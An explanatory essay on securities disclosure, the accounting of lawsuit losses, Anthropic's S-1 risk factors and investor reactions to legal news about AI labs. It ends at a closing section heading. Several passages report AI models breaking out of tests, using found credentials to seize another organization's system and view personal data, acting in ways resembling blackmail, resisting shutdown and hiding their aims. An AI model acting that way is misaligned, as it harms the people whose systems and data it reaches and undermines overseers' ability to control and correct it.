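US disclosure law mainly protects the people who buy a lab's shares, although customers, taxpayers and people with unpaid court judgments against the lab may also bear part of its losses. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks and lawsuits and record some likely losses in its accounts. Anthropic has now done this at great length, while OpenAI has not yet had to do it publicly.

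### What the law requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out what company filings must contain in Regulation S-K. Item 105 requires a "risk factors" section describing every material risk to the company, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Warnings that could apply to any business must go at the end of the section.

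Item 105 does not require companies to disclose probabilities or amounts, so a company can warn of slower sales and of a global catastrophe without saying how likely it thinks either is.

Item 103 covers legal proceedings. For each material case, the company must name the court and the main parties, and explain what the plaintiff alleges and wants. It must also report cases it knows a government is planning. It can leave out routine litigation, and any suit mainly about damages if the claim is no more than 10% of its current assets (cash and anything it expects to turn into cash within a year).

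That is a high threshold for a rich company. If all of Anthropic's $131 billion counted as current assets, the threshold would be at least $13 billion, about four times the most it could have owed in the larger music publishers' suit. But a company must add together suits that raise largely the same issues, as many copyright cases against AI labs do. It may also have to describe a smaller case if leaving it out would mislead investors, for example because the plaintiff is asking the court to block an important product.

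### How a lawsuit reaches the accounts

A pending lawsuit is a loss contingency, a possible loss from a past event. The US accounting standard ASC 450 sorts such losses by likelihood. If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company must subtract it from profit immediately. If a loss is reasonably possible (more than remote but less than likely), the company describes it in a note to its financial statements and either gives a range for the loss or states that it can't estimate one. If a loss is remote, the company usually doesn't have to mention it.

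The table applies these rules to an imaginary listed company that faced the same events as Anthropic in Bartz, the authors' suit over pirated books.

| Event | Likelihood of loss | What the accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Authors sue (August 2024) | Remote, if the company's lawyers are confident | Nothing |
| Judge certifies a class (July 2025) | At least reasonably possible | A note about the suit, perhaps with a range |
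| Both sides agree terms (August 2025) | Probable, with a known amount | A $1.5 billion charge against profit |
| Three of four instalments paid (August 2026) | Certain | A remaining debt of $450 million |

The company's lawyers might have thought a loss was probable as soon as the judge certified the class. If they could estimate a range of losses but had no best estimate, the company would have had to record the bottom of the range and disclose in a note that the loss could be larger. The legal minimum for the 482,460 works on the final list was $362 million, about a quarter of the eventual settlement.

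Companies often say in the notes to their financial statements that they can't estimate the loss from a lawsuit. Early in a case this is usually true, but they also have a reason not to publish an estimate, because they know the plaintiffs' lawyers will read it.

A booked loss can be very different from an expected loss. The invented lab with a 25% chance of losing a $10 billion copyright case had an expected loss of $2.5 billion, but it would book nothing because it would probably win. The lab with a 5% chance of losing 100 linked suits might not mention the possible $100 billion loss in a note, if its managers considered 5% remote. The accounts therefore contain the least information about rare but enormous losses, and investors have to look for those in the risk factors.

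### Why a prospectus warns about so much

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed. They don't have to prove intent to deceive, and usually don't have to show that they read the document. The company has very few defences, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they checked carefully. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) counts 22 banks on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, and this liability gave each of them a reason to ask for more warnings.

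The damages can be very large, while an unnecessary warning costs a company almost nothing. Buyers can generally recover the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares were worth when they sued. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amended version filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If investors had bought them all at $78 and an undisclosed problem had cut the price to $58, they could have claimed $16.5 billion, 11 times the Bartz settlement. The final sale was larger. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall.

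Warnings can also protect a company from lawsuits over its forecasts. In 1993 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus had warned them in detail about the project's risks. The court added that a vague, generic disclaimer would not have been enough. Congress gave listed companies stronger protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic's prospectus gets only the older protection from court rulings like this one.

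A warning can mislead if a company says something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw and told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021. Two years later it allowed a similar suit against Facebook, which had warned that others might misuse its data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had.

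Facebook argued to the Supreme Court that readers understand risk factors to be about the future. The justices heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed it without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's view therefore still applies to suits in federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

The Facebook decision helps explain some awkward wording in Anthropic's S-1. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A lawyer who had read the decision would insist on "have been", which discloses that the safeguards have already been circumvented.

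### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's.

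Fear of AI accounts for only part of the length. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines don't raise that fear, used 50,400 words in its own filing, according to Mills. Anthropic's public list of risks was also longer than the one in a confidential draft that Reuters had seen, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). The SEC eventually publishes its comments on such filings, which may show whether it asked for the additions.

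Most of the warnings are general, but some come with facts that an investor can check.

| Subject | General warning | Specific fact | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by Claude | People could sue for negligence, defective design or failure to warn | Four models broke out of tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours | Almazora |
| Safety pauses | A pause could delay revenue and help competitors | Anthropic put off training its next base model for more than a month | Almazora |
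| Weapons | Malicious users could get round the safeguards | Its best models have already shown abilities that could help weapon makers | ABC News |
| Computing costs | Anthropic could pay for capacity it doesn't need | It has underestimated its needs in the past | Mills |

Anthropic gave investors a particularly detailed account of the break-outs. While working on a task that could not be completed, one model found a stored password and used it to take control of another organization's system. It also collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, had found no sign that the models were trying to evade oversight, and had suspended some of its tests. The company had already disclosed break-outs over the summer, so investors who followed the news had heard much of this before.

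Anthropic said that the copyright law on training was unsettled and that courts had not decided how to interpret open-source licences when a lab trains on code. According to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, Anthropic also said it believed in good faith that its own conduct was fair use. The site understood this to cover both acquiring and using the data. Acquisition is harder to defend, since Judge Alsup ruled against Anthropic over its library of pirated books.

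Calling this a belief gives Anthropic only partial protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

Anthropic's S-1 also covers legal questions raised in cases involving other labs. Anthropic said courts had not decided whether an AI system is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much it owes people its models harm. The families suing OpenAI face the same question. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it was unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and whether courts will enforce contractual limits on liability. If they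 don't, the caps in the labs' contracts with business customers would protect the labs much less.

Anthropic described two specific government actions already under way, the Pentagon dispute and the FTC's inquiry. Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the filing's political risks. Anthropic's warnings about public resistance are much vaguer. It said data centres had caused controversy over land, water and electricity, and that new rules or charges could hurt its business. It also said a serious accident at any lab could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. The accident warning matters more to investors, because they could not avoid such a loss by choosing a different lab.

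Nolan reports that the filing also treats the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk. Amodei speaks often and bluntly about AI, and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Those statements, and the S-1 itself, could help someone suing for negligence or failure to warn, who has to show that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger.

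The catastrophe warnings received the most attention. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. Nolan adds that Anthropic expects it may become harder to measure whether its models are doing what people intend, because the models have become better at hiding their aims.

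### What changed a week later

Anthropic filed its first amendment on 2 November, adding accounts for July to September. Revenue was $17.0 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion reported earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The adjusted margin reported earlier had implied a profit of about $1.8 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations could explain most of the difference.

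The loss makes Anthropic look less able to absorb a judgment than the adjusted profit did. But the donation charge used no cash, and the company attributed the rest of the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and high prices. It expects to pay less under its longer contracts. In the amendment, Anthropic also reported about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, which is more than twice the $417 billion of future leases in the original filing.

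One new risk factor concerned the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for which safeguards it must have as its models improve. Rijo reports that Anthropic expected it might "imminently" reach the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, which would trigger extra safety requirements. This warning is more useful to investors than one about rogue AI in general, because it concerns a specific threshold that Anthropic thinks may be close. Reaching that threshold could also cause delays or raise costs soon after the listing.

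### What OpenAI and SpaceX have said

OpenAI has sold its shares only privately. Section 11 doesn't cover private sales, and no SEC rule requires a list of risk factors when every buyer is a wealthy or professional investor. The law against securities fraud still prohibits lying to these buyers, so companies often give them a document that resembles a prospectus.

In a document for its March 2026 funding round, OpenAI warned investors that Microsoft supplied a substantial part of its money and computing power, and that ending or changing the partnership could hurt the business, according to South in *What OpenAI’s IPO Risk Disclosure Really Tells Us About Microsoft’s Position*. South considered the warning a legal formality rather than a sign of trouble between the two companies. That is reasonable, since any company that relied so heavily on one partner would have to mention it.

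The public has learned little more from OpenAI's confidential filing in June. SEC staff review a draft in private, and the company does not have to publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Until then, the rules restrict what it can announce. When Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential draft on 1 June, it said little except that it might sell shares and had not set their number or price. Almost five months passed before outsiders could officially read its risk factors.

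Investors can read what the families and states allege against OpenAI in public court complaints, but they can't see whether OpenAI has booked a loss for any of these cases or which losses it considers reasonably possible. OpenAI will have to answer both questions in its public S-1, though it may say that it can't estimate the amounts.

SpaceX's 38 pages of risk factors covered rockets and satellites as well as xAI and Grok, so comparing page counts is a poor way to judge how well it described AI risks. The suits over Grok's sexualized images show how a serious problem can be financially small for a large company. The $150 million that 1,000 children could claim would exceed Item 103's threshold of 10% of current assets only if SpaceX had less than $1.5 billion of such assets, far less than a company of its size would normally hold. SpaceX would still have to disclose the suits if they were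 material for another reason, such as the risk that regulators would restrict Grok.

### Do the warnings help investors?

Mowshowitz complains that documents like Anthropic's S-1 are "mostly repetitious boilerplate". Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Investors can't learn much from a warning that could appear in any technology company's prospectus.

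But Mowshowitz also says that the parts that matter still deserve attention, and research supports him. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (2016), by Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, found that share prices reacted more strongly to US companies' annual reports when the risk factors mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts more often. By that standard, the passages on the break-outs and the training delay are useful, but many of the others aren't. Anthropic could have made the useful passages easier to find by cutting the rest, but Section 11 gave it little reason to.

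Critics also say the warnings protect Anthropic more than they inform investors. The warnings do protect it, because an investor who loses money after a break-out will find it hard to claim they weren't warned. But Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that clear warnings let people decide whether to risk their money, and called this transparency one of the strengths of US markets. Protecting the company and informing investors overlap more than critics acknowledge, because courts give the most protection to specific warnings, which also inform investors best.

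A risk warning doesn't excuse a false statement elsewhere in the document, and it has no effect on a claim by someone who was hurt by Claude and never bought a share.

Readers also disagree about whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger or played it down. Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of such offerings, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. Anthropic used dramatic language, but it mostly presented extinction as a concern that people had raised and left out the probability that Amodei has given in public. Anthropic could fairly reply that the rules don't require probabilities and that Amodei's figure is a personal guess, but investors might still want to know that its chief executive puts the chance of disaster at one in ten or more.

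Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues that Anthropic's S-1 covers harm to the public only when it might cost the company money. He found that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, in which workers lose abilities because a machine does the work for them. He keeps a register of AI's harms, which has 103 entries so far. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else.

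Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort, not results. OpenAI's business, also a public benefit corporation, has the same duty. This duty weakens one reply Anthropic could make to Chakravorti, that a prospectus is meant for investors. Anthropic could also reply that it shouldn't have to answer for other companies' systems, since Chakravorti's examples include a Dutch fraud algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI.

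Investors also have a financial reason to want this information, because harm to other people often becomes a cost to shareholders later, as it did when families began suing OpenAI. If a lab published how often its chatbot discouraged users from seeking help, investors would have an early warning of lawsuits. Plaintiffs could also use the count as evidence, so the lab has a strong reason not to publish it unless a law requires it.

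### When shareholders sue

Shareholder lawsuits over AI rose from 7 in 2023 to 15 in 2024, according to the consultancy Cornerstone Research. Many accuse a company of exaggerating what its AI could do or how soon it would be ready. Apple shareholders sued the company in June 2025, saying it had understated how long it would need to add advanced AI to its voice assistant, Siri. The SEC has brought similar cases, though the early penalties were small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

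A suit against Oracle is closer to the risks in Anthropic's S-1. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, then within weeks sought $38 billion in loans to build data centres for OpenAI. The bonds lost value as investors began to see Oracle as a riskier borrower. In January 2026 bondholders sued Oracle and the banks that had sold the bonds, saying the offering documents should have disclosed how much more Oracle needed to borrow. They sued under the Securities Act, so they don't have to prove that Oracle meant to mislead them. Anthropic's disclosure of $895 billion in commitments makes the same claim much harder to bring against it.

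People who bought shares in Anthropic's offering must sue under Section 11 within a year of discovering a problem, and no later than November 2029. If another model breaks out of a test before then and the share price falls, their lawyers will compare what Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 with what its staff knew at the time. The owner of a hacked system could sue separately.

A shareholder suit over a concealed problem can cost a company more than a suit by the users affected. Google paid $7.5 million to settle with Google+ users whose data it had exposed. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million, almost 47 times as much, to settle with shareholders who said it had hidden the flaw that exposed the data.

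## How have investors weighed legal risk against growth?

Alphabet's shareholders sued over the Google+ flaw because the share price had dropped when the news came out. The effect of claims against AI labs is rarely so easy to see. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, Anthropic's have done so only since 19 November 2026, and Microsoft is so large that an expensive lawsuit hardly affects its share price. The labs' valuations have risen despite repeated legal setbacks, but their revenue has grown too, which may have hidden the damage.

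### Valuations beside legal events

Each multiple in the table is the company's valuation divided by its annualized revenue. A higher multiple means investors paid more for each dollar of current sales.

| Company and date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple | Recent legal news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 | $1.5 billion settlement with authors (terms agreed in August) |
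| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | Music publishers' $3 billion suit (January) |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 | Pentagon blacklist (February and March) |
| Anthropic, November 2026, at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 | Export order (June), FTC inquiry (October) |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $13 billion | 38 | Raine family's suit (August) |
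| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $23 billion | 37 | Seven more suits over suicides and delusions (November) |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 | Musk's defeat (May), suits by nine states (June and October) |

Anthropic's revenue for February and May comes from *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a research note for the data firm PitchBook. The last OpenAI row is based on *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The table's figure for Anthropic's listing is scaled down from the Associated Press' figure of $1.75 trillion at the first day's close.

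Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, a week after telling a court it had agreed to settle with the authors. The settlement would use up about 12% of the new money, but investors still valued Anthropic at three times what they had in March. They might have paid more without the settlement, or less if the case had been heading for trial, but there is no way to tell from the price.

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew more than ninefold and its valuation about fivefold. If investors had still paid September's multiple of 37 times revenue, they would have valued the company at about $1.7 trillion in May instead of $965 billion. Some of that gap could be a discount for legal risk, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic during that period, but multiples also usually fall as a company grows, because each further doubling is harder.

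OpenAI faces many more plaintiffs than Anthropic, but Rolfes found in June that it had the higher valuation multiple, between 26 and 34 compared with 20.5 for Anthropic. Some of the difference is due to accounting. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud resellers, including the resellers' share. Without that share, and without sales to Amazon and Google, Rolfes puts Anthropic's multiple at 28 to 39. Any discount for legal risk is too small to detect among differences like these.

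### How an event study works

An event study tests whether a share price moved more than usual when a piece of news came out. The analyst first looks at ordinary trading days, often 100 to 250 of them, to learn how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is whatever that pattern leaves unexplained on the day of the news:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

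Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average drift when the market is flat. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market falls 1%, the share should fall 1.2%. If the share instead falls 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%. By convention, analysts take an abnormal return seriously only if it is at least about twice the size of the share's usual unexplained movement.

Suppose a new lawsuit gives Microsoft an expected loss of $10 billion. Microsoft was worth roughly $3 trillion in early 2026, so the news should lower its price by 0.33%. A plausible standard deviation for its unexplained daily movement is 1.2%, or $36 billion. A lawsuit would have to cost shareholders about $71 billion, seven times as much, to stand out from that movement.

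Averaging many events helps because unrelated movements tend to cancel out. But an analyst would need about 100 independent suits of this size for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and Microsoft has faced far fewer.

The effect of the New York Times' December 2023 suit on Microsoft's share price is hard to detect. The shares slipped 0.2% that day while the S&P 500 rose 0.1%, which, assuming a β of 1, suggests that investors took about $8 billion off the company's value. The next day the shares rose 0.3% in a flat market, which erased the apparent loss. By contrast, Microsoft fell 10% on 29 January 2026, losing $357 billion in value, after its results worried investors about cloud growth and spending on AI.

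Microsoft is an even poorer proxy for OpenAI. With a 27% stake, it would bear $2.7 billion of a $10 billion loss at OpenAI, or 0.09% of its own value. Musk's expert had put Microsoft's wrongful gains at up to $25.1 billion. If investors had given Musk a one-in-five chance of winning all of that, the verdict against him should have lifted Microsoft's shares by 0.17%. OpenAI had no daily share price that could react to the verdict, and almost six months passed before reports of a new price.

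### News that investors already expected

An event study also misses whatever investors had already priced in. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, but it had opened a criminal inquiry in April, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Under Scrutiny Amid Legal Challenges* (Miller, 2026) reported that traders' odds of OpenAI listing by the end of the year slipped from 72% to 71% around the day of the suit. The odds of a $2.5 trillion valuation by then rose from 24% to 24.5%. Traders may have expected the suit or thought it unimportant. They were also wrong about the listing, which OpenAI ruled out in September.

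In a 2009 study of shareholder class actions, Amar Gande and Craig Lewis found that investors lowered a company's share price when its competitors were sued, so the price fell less on the day the company itself was sued. The more likely a company was to face a suit, the more its filing-day fall understated the total loss. This pattern fits OpenAI well, since it has been facing new plaintiffs for three years.

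Most academic event studies of litigation cover shareholder suits and fraud, because hundreds of listed companies have faced them. Even then, researchers lose many cases for lack of data. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) starts with 845 securities class actions but has share prices for only 496. Very few listed companies have faced suits over AI training or chatbot deaths, so the same methods would have few cases to analyze.

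Older studies suggest that reputational damage is larger when a company misstates its accounts than when it pollutes. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined 585 US companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. In 2008 they estimated that these companies lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. But when Karpoff and other colleagues studied companies caught polluting, shareholders' losses roughly equalled the legal penalties. Investors and lenders stop trusting a company that has deceived them, while a polluter's customers are often not the people it has harmed.

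That logic leads to two predictions, both so far unconfirmed. Copyright suits should cost a lab little beyond the damages and licences, because few novelists are important customers. A finding that a lab misled parents or businesses about safety could cost it far more than the penalty.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including extra shares for the banks, according to Anthropic (2026). The shares then swung widely.

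| Date | Closing price | Change | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97 | +17% on the offer price | US indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% | Nvidia, Meta and Oracle fell too |
| 24 November | About $81 | −6.5% | Two AI cloud companies fell 8% in early trading |
| 27 November | About $92 | +11.0% | US indexes rose |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Anthropic announced a training delay |
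| 3 December | About $121 | +8.3% | US indexes were mixed |

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that the first-day rise was more striking because the wider market was weak. On the second day the company lost $109 billion of market value, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Blame Game Has Begun Over Anthropic's Turbulent Trading Debut* (Driebusch, Clark and colleagues, 2026). That figure implies about 13 billion shares, while the Associated Press' valuation of $1.75 trillion implies 18 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that staff and holders of convertible notes have yet to receive.

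Investors told the Journal that Anthropic's shares stumbled after their debut because of angry fund managers who had been shut out of the offering and poor planning by the banks. AI shares had already been falling because of cloud companies' borrowing costs and a scandal at Nvidia. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026), a Reuters story, described Anthropic as a proxy for AI investments in general. When investors treat a share as a proxy, bad news about any AI company can lower its price.

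Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 IPO price for the first time on 24 November, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. The result of an event study would depend on the benchmark. Anthropic was down 9% that morning, and the AI cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius were down 8%, according to Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*. Measured against those two, Anthropic's fall was barely abnormal.

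Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. The shares rose 15.86% that day while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Some investors may have welcomed the caution, but it would be naive to use an event study to attribute the whole 14% difference, or roughly $200 billion in market value, to the delay. The shares had also gained 11% in the previous session, before the announcement, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

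When comparing share prices with legal news, the time of day matters as well as the date. On 4 December, Anthropic's shares reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 in New York, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. By 10:07 they were down 7% on the day, 东方财富网's *Anthropic日内跌幅扩大至7%* (2026) reported. 东方财富网 did not report until 13:02 that the European Union was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

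The report, 东方财富网's *Anthropic与OpenAI因AI智能体逃逸问题面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), appeared about three hours after the fall. Chip shares had also slumped that morning, with an index of them down 6%, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). An analyst who knew only the date could easily have attributed the earlier drop to the EU investigation.

If Anthropic's shares typically move by about 8% a day, as they did on several of these days, legal news would have to move them by about 16% to stand out. A move that size is more than $200 billion, well over a hundred times the Bartz settlement. Anthropic also won't have had 100 ordinary trading days until the spring of 2027.

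### What investors and analysts say they do

Investors often ask law firms with no part in a case to estimate the range of outcomes, Lise Buyer told CNBC the day after California sued OpenAI, according to 中新经纬. Buyer is a partner at Class V Group, which advises companies on listing their shares. She said investors then consider the risk together with the timing of the listing and how long they plan to hold the shares. She thinks the offer price reflects investors' combined view of all the risks. Her clients are companies that want to list, so she has some interest in presenting the offer price as reliable, but her description is plausible because a fund considering a purchase of several billion dollars can easily afford a second legal opinion.

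Buyer added that this works only if investors can choose whether to buy, and some can't. In May 2026 a group of state attorneys general asked the US securities regulator to scrutinize OpenAI's planned offering. Their letter said state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" because they own funds that would have to hold the shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*. One of the attorneys general, Austin Knudsen of Montana, has since sued OpenAI. The point about forced buyers also applies to Anthropic, which joins the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December. Funds that track the index must then buy its shares, whatever their managers think of its lawsuits.

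Analysts who value the labs spend much more time on growth than on legal risk. Rolfes scores AI companies on capital efficiency, revenue quality, computing supply, governance and how well they can fend off competitors, with no separate category for lawsuits. His estimates of Anthropic's fair value run from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion, depending mainly on its margins and revenue in 2030.

His assumptions show why a one-off legal bill gets so little attention. He discounts cash flow at 12% a year and expects it to grow 3% a year after 2030. If revenue reached $400 billion in 2030, one percentage point of cash-flow margin would be worth about $28 billion today. A $10 billion judgment would cost about a third of that, but a permanent royalty to copyright owners of 1% of revenue would cost the full $28 billion. An analyst who leaves out lawsuits may therefore be overestimating the margin.

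PitchBook sells research to investors and does not depend on Anthropic's shares rising, but others have more at stake. Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush all stayed positive when the shares fell below $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). US rules bar the banks that sold a new share from publishing research on it for at least ten days, so these three probably had no part in the sale. Brokers still earn money when clients trade, and may hope to work for Anthropic later. Cathie Wood, who profits if other investors stop worrying because her firm ARK bought $90.8 million of the shares, said "We're climbing a wall of worry" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

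Some analysts expected a discount for reasons related to legal risk. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against the public good could put off some investors, particularly if the Pentagon dispute drew attention to it. Tamlin Bason of Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells research to financial firms, expected copyright suits to make going public harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

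Lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about risk, because they get no share of the growth. In September 2025 the credit rating agency Moody's warned about the risk in Oracle's $300 billion of AI contracts, most of it with OpenAI, because they made Oracle dependent on a few customers. A large judgment against OpenAI would make that dependence riskier, even though Oracle is not a party to the suits.

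### OpenAI's decision to wait

When OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, it said a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans would be easier as a private company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that he said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" "given everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so.

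The timing supports his explanation. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction only days earlier. Curry thought staying private could let OpenAI spend on safety and infrastructure without pressure from public shareholders. He also pointed out that it would delay disclosures useful to customers.

Safety and legal risk are hard to separate here. Had OpenAI not waited, it would have been writing its prospectus, which carries legal liability, while it was still learning what its models had done. Waiting gave it time to investigate the incident and to describe it as something it had dealt with.

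The copyright litigation is a less convincing reason for the delay. Judge Stein could rule on fair use before a 2027 listing, and a win would help OpenAI, but the company could end up selling shares during a trial. Waiting also gave California and Oregon time to sue.

OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. Its losses exceeded its revenue at the start of the year, and a prospectus would have let investors compare it directly with Anthropic. Altman may have been both sincere about safety and glad to avoid that comparison.

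OpenAI faced doubtful investors even as a private company. In October it cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion for a round of up to $30 billion, which people familiar with the plan called an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion. Reports of the cut came 11 days after eight states sued, but the earlier target was $1.4 trillion, so legal risk would have to explain a fall of $150 billion, more than eight times what Meta agreed to pay nearly every state. Investors' growing doubts about AI shares are a more likely cause.

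### When liability became concrete

Companies in other industries have gone through the same sequence of claims, verdicts and settlements. Their share prices reacted in very different ways.

| Event | Amount | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker wins against Brown & Williamson, August 1996 | $750,000 | Philip Morris, a competitor, fell 14% |
| Gardener wins against Monsanto over the weedkiller Roundup, August 2018 | $289 million | Its new owner, Bayer, fell about 10% |
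| Oklahoma wins against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, August 2019 | $572 million | Johnson & Johnson rose |
| Reports of Facebook's privacy penalty, July 2019 | $5 billion | Facebook rose about 2% |

Philip Morris lost about $12 billion of market value in a day after the 1996 verdict, though it was not a defendant in the case. Tobacco companies had almost never lost a lawsuit to a smoker, and the verdict was a sign that thousands of other claims might succeed.

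For Bayer's shareholders, too, the number of claimants mattered far more than the first jury's award. Bayer bought Monsanto two months before the first Roundup verdict, knowing that thousands of people blamed the weedkiller for their cancer. On the next trading day after the verdict, Bayer lost about €10 billion of market value, around 40 times the award. By June 2019, after two more defeats, its shares had fallen by about 40%. In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion, or about $100,000 a claim, to settle most of the claims, which had grown from about 8,000 at the time of the first verdict to about 125,000. The number of claimants would also matter far more than the first award if families began winning against OpenAI.

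Johnson & Johnson's shares rose after a much larger opioid verdict against it in Oklahoma, because the state had asked for about $17 billion and investors had expected a worse result. A higher court later threw out the verdict. Mallinckrodt and Endo, which were smaller opioid makers, went bankrupt, and their shareholders lost everything. An AI lab with little cash and heavy losses might be more like them than like Johnson & Johnson.

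Facebook's experience is the most encouraging for the labs. Its shares fell 7% on the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica revelations in March 2018 and recovered within about two months. They fell 19% in one day that July, when the company forecast slower growth and higher costs, partly for security and privacy. Investors reacted more strongly to the scandal's likely effect on profits than to the scandal itself.

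Settling can help an entire industry. In 1998 the big tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and covered much of it by raising cigarette prices. AI labs may find it harder to raise prices, because businesses can change models more easily than addicted smokers could quit. Rolfes told Morningstar that cheap open models from Nvidia could force Anthropic's prices down. A lab would struggle to pass on licensing costs if users of those open models did not have to pay them too.

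### Small, priced in or ignored?

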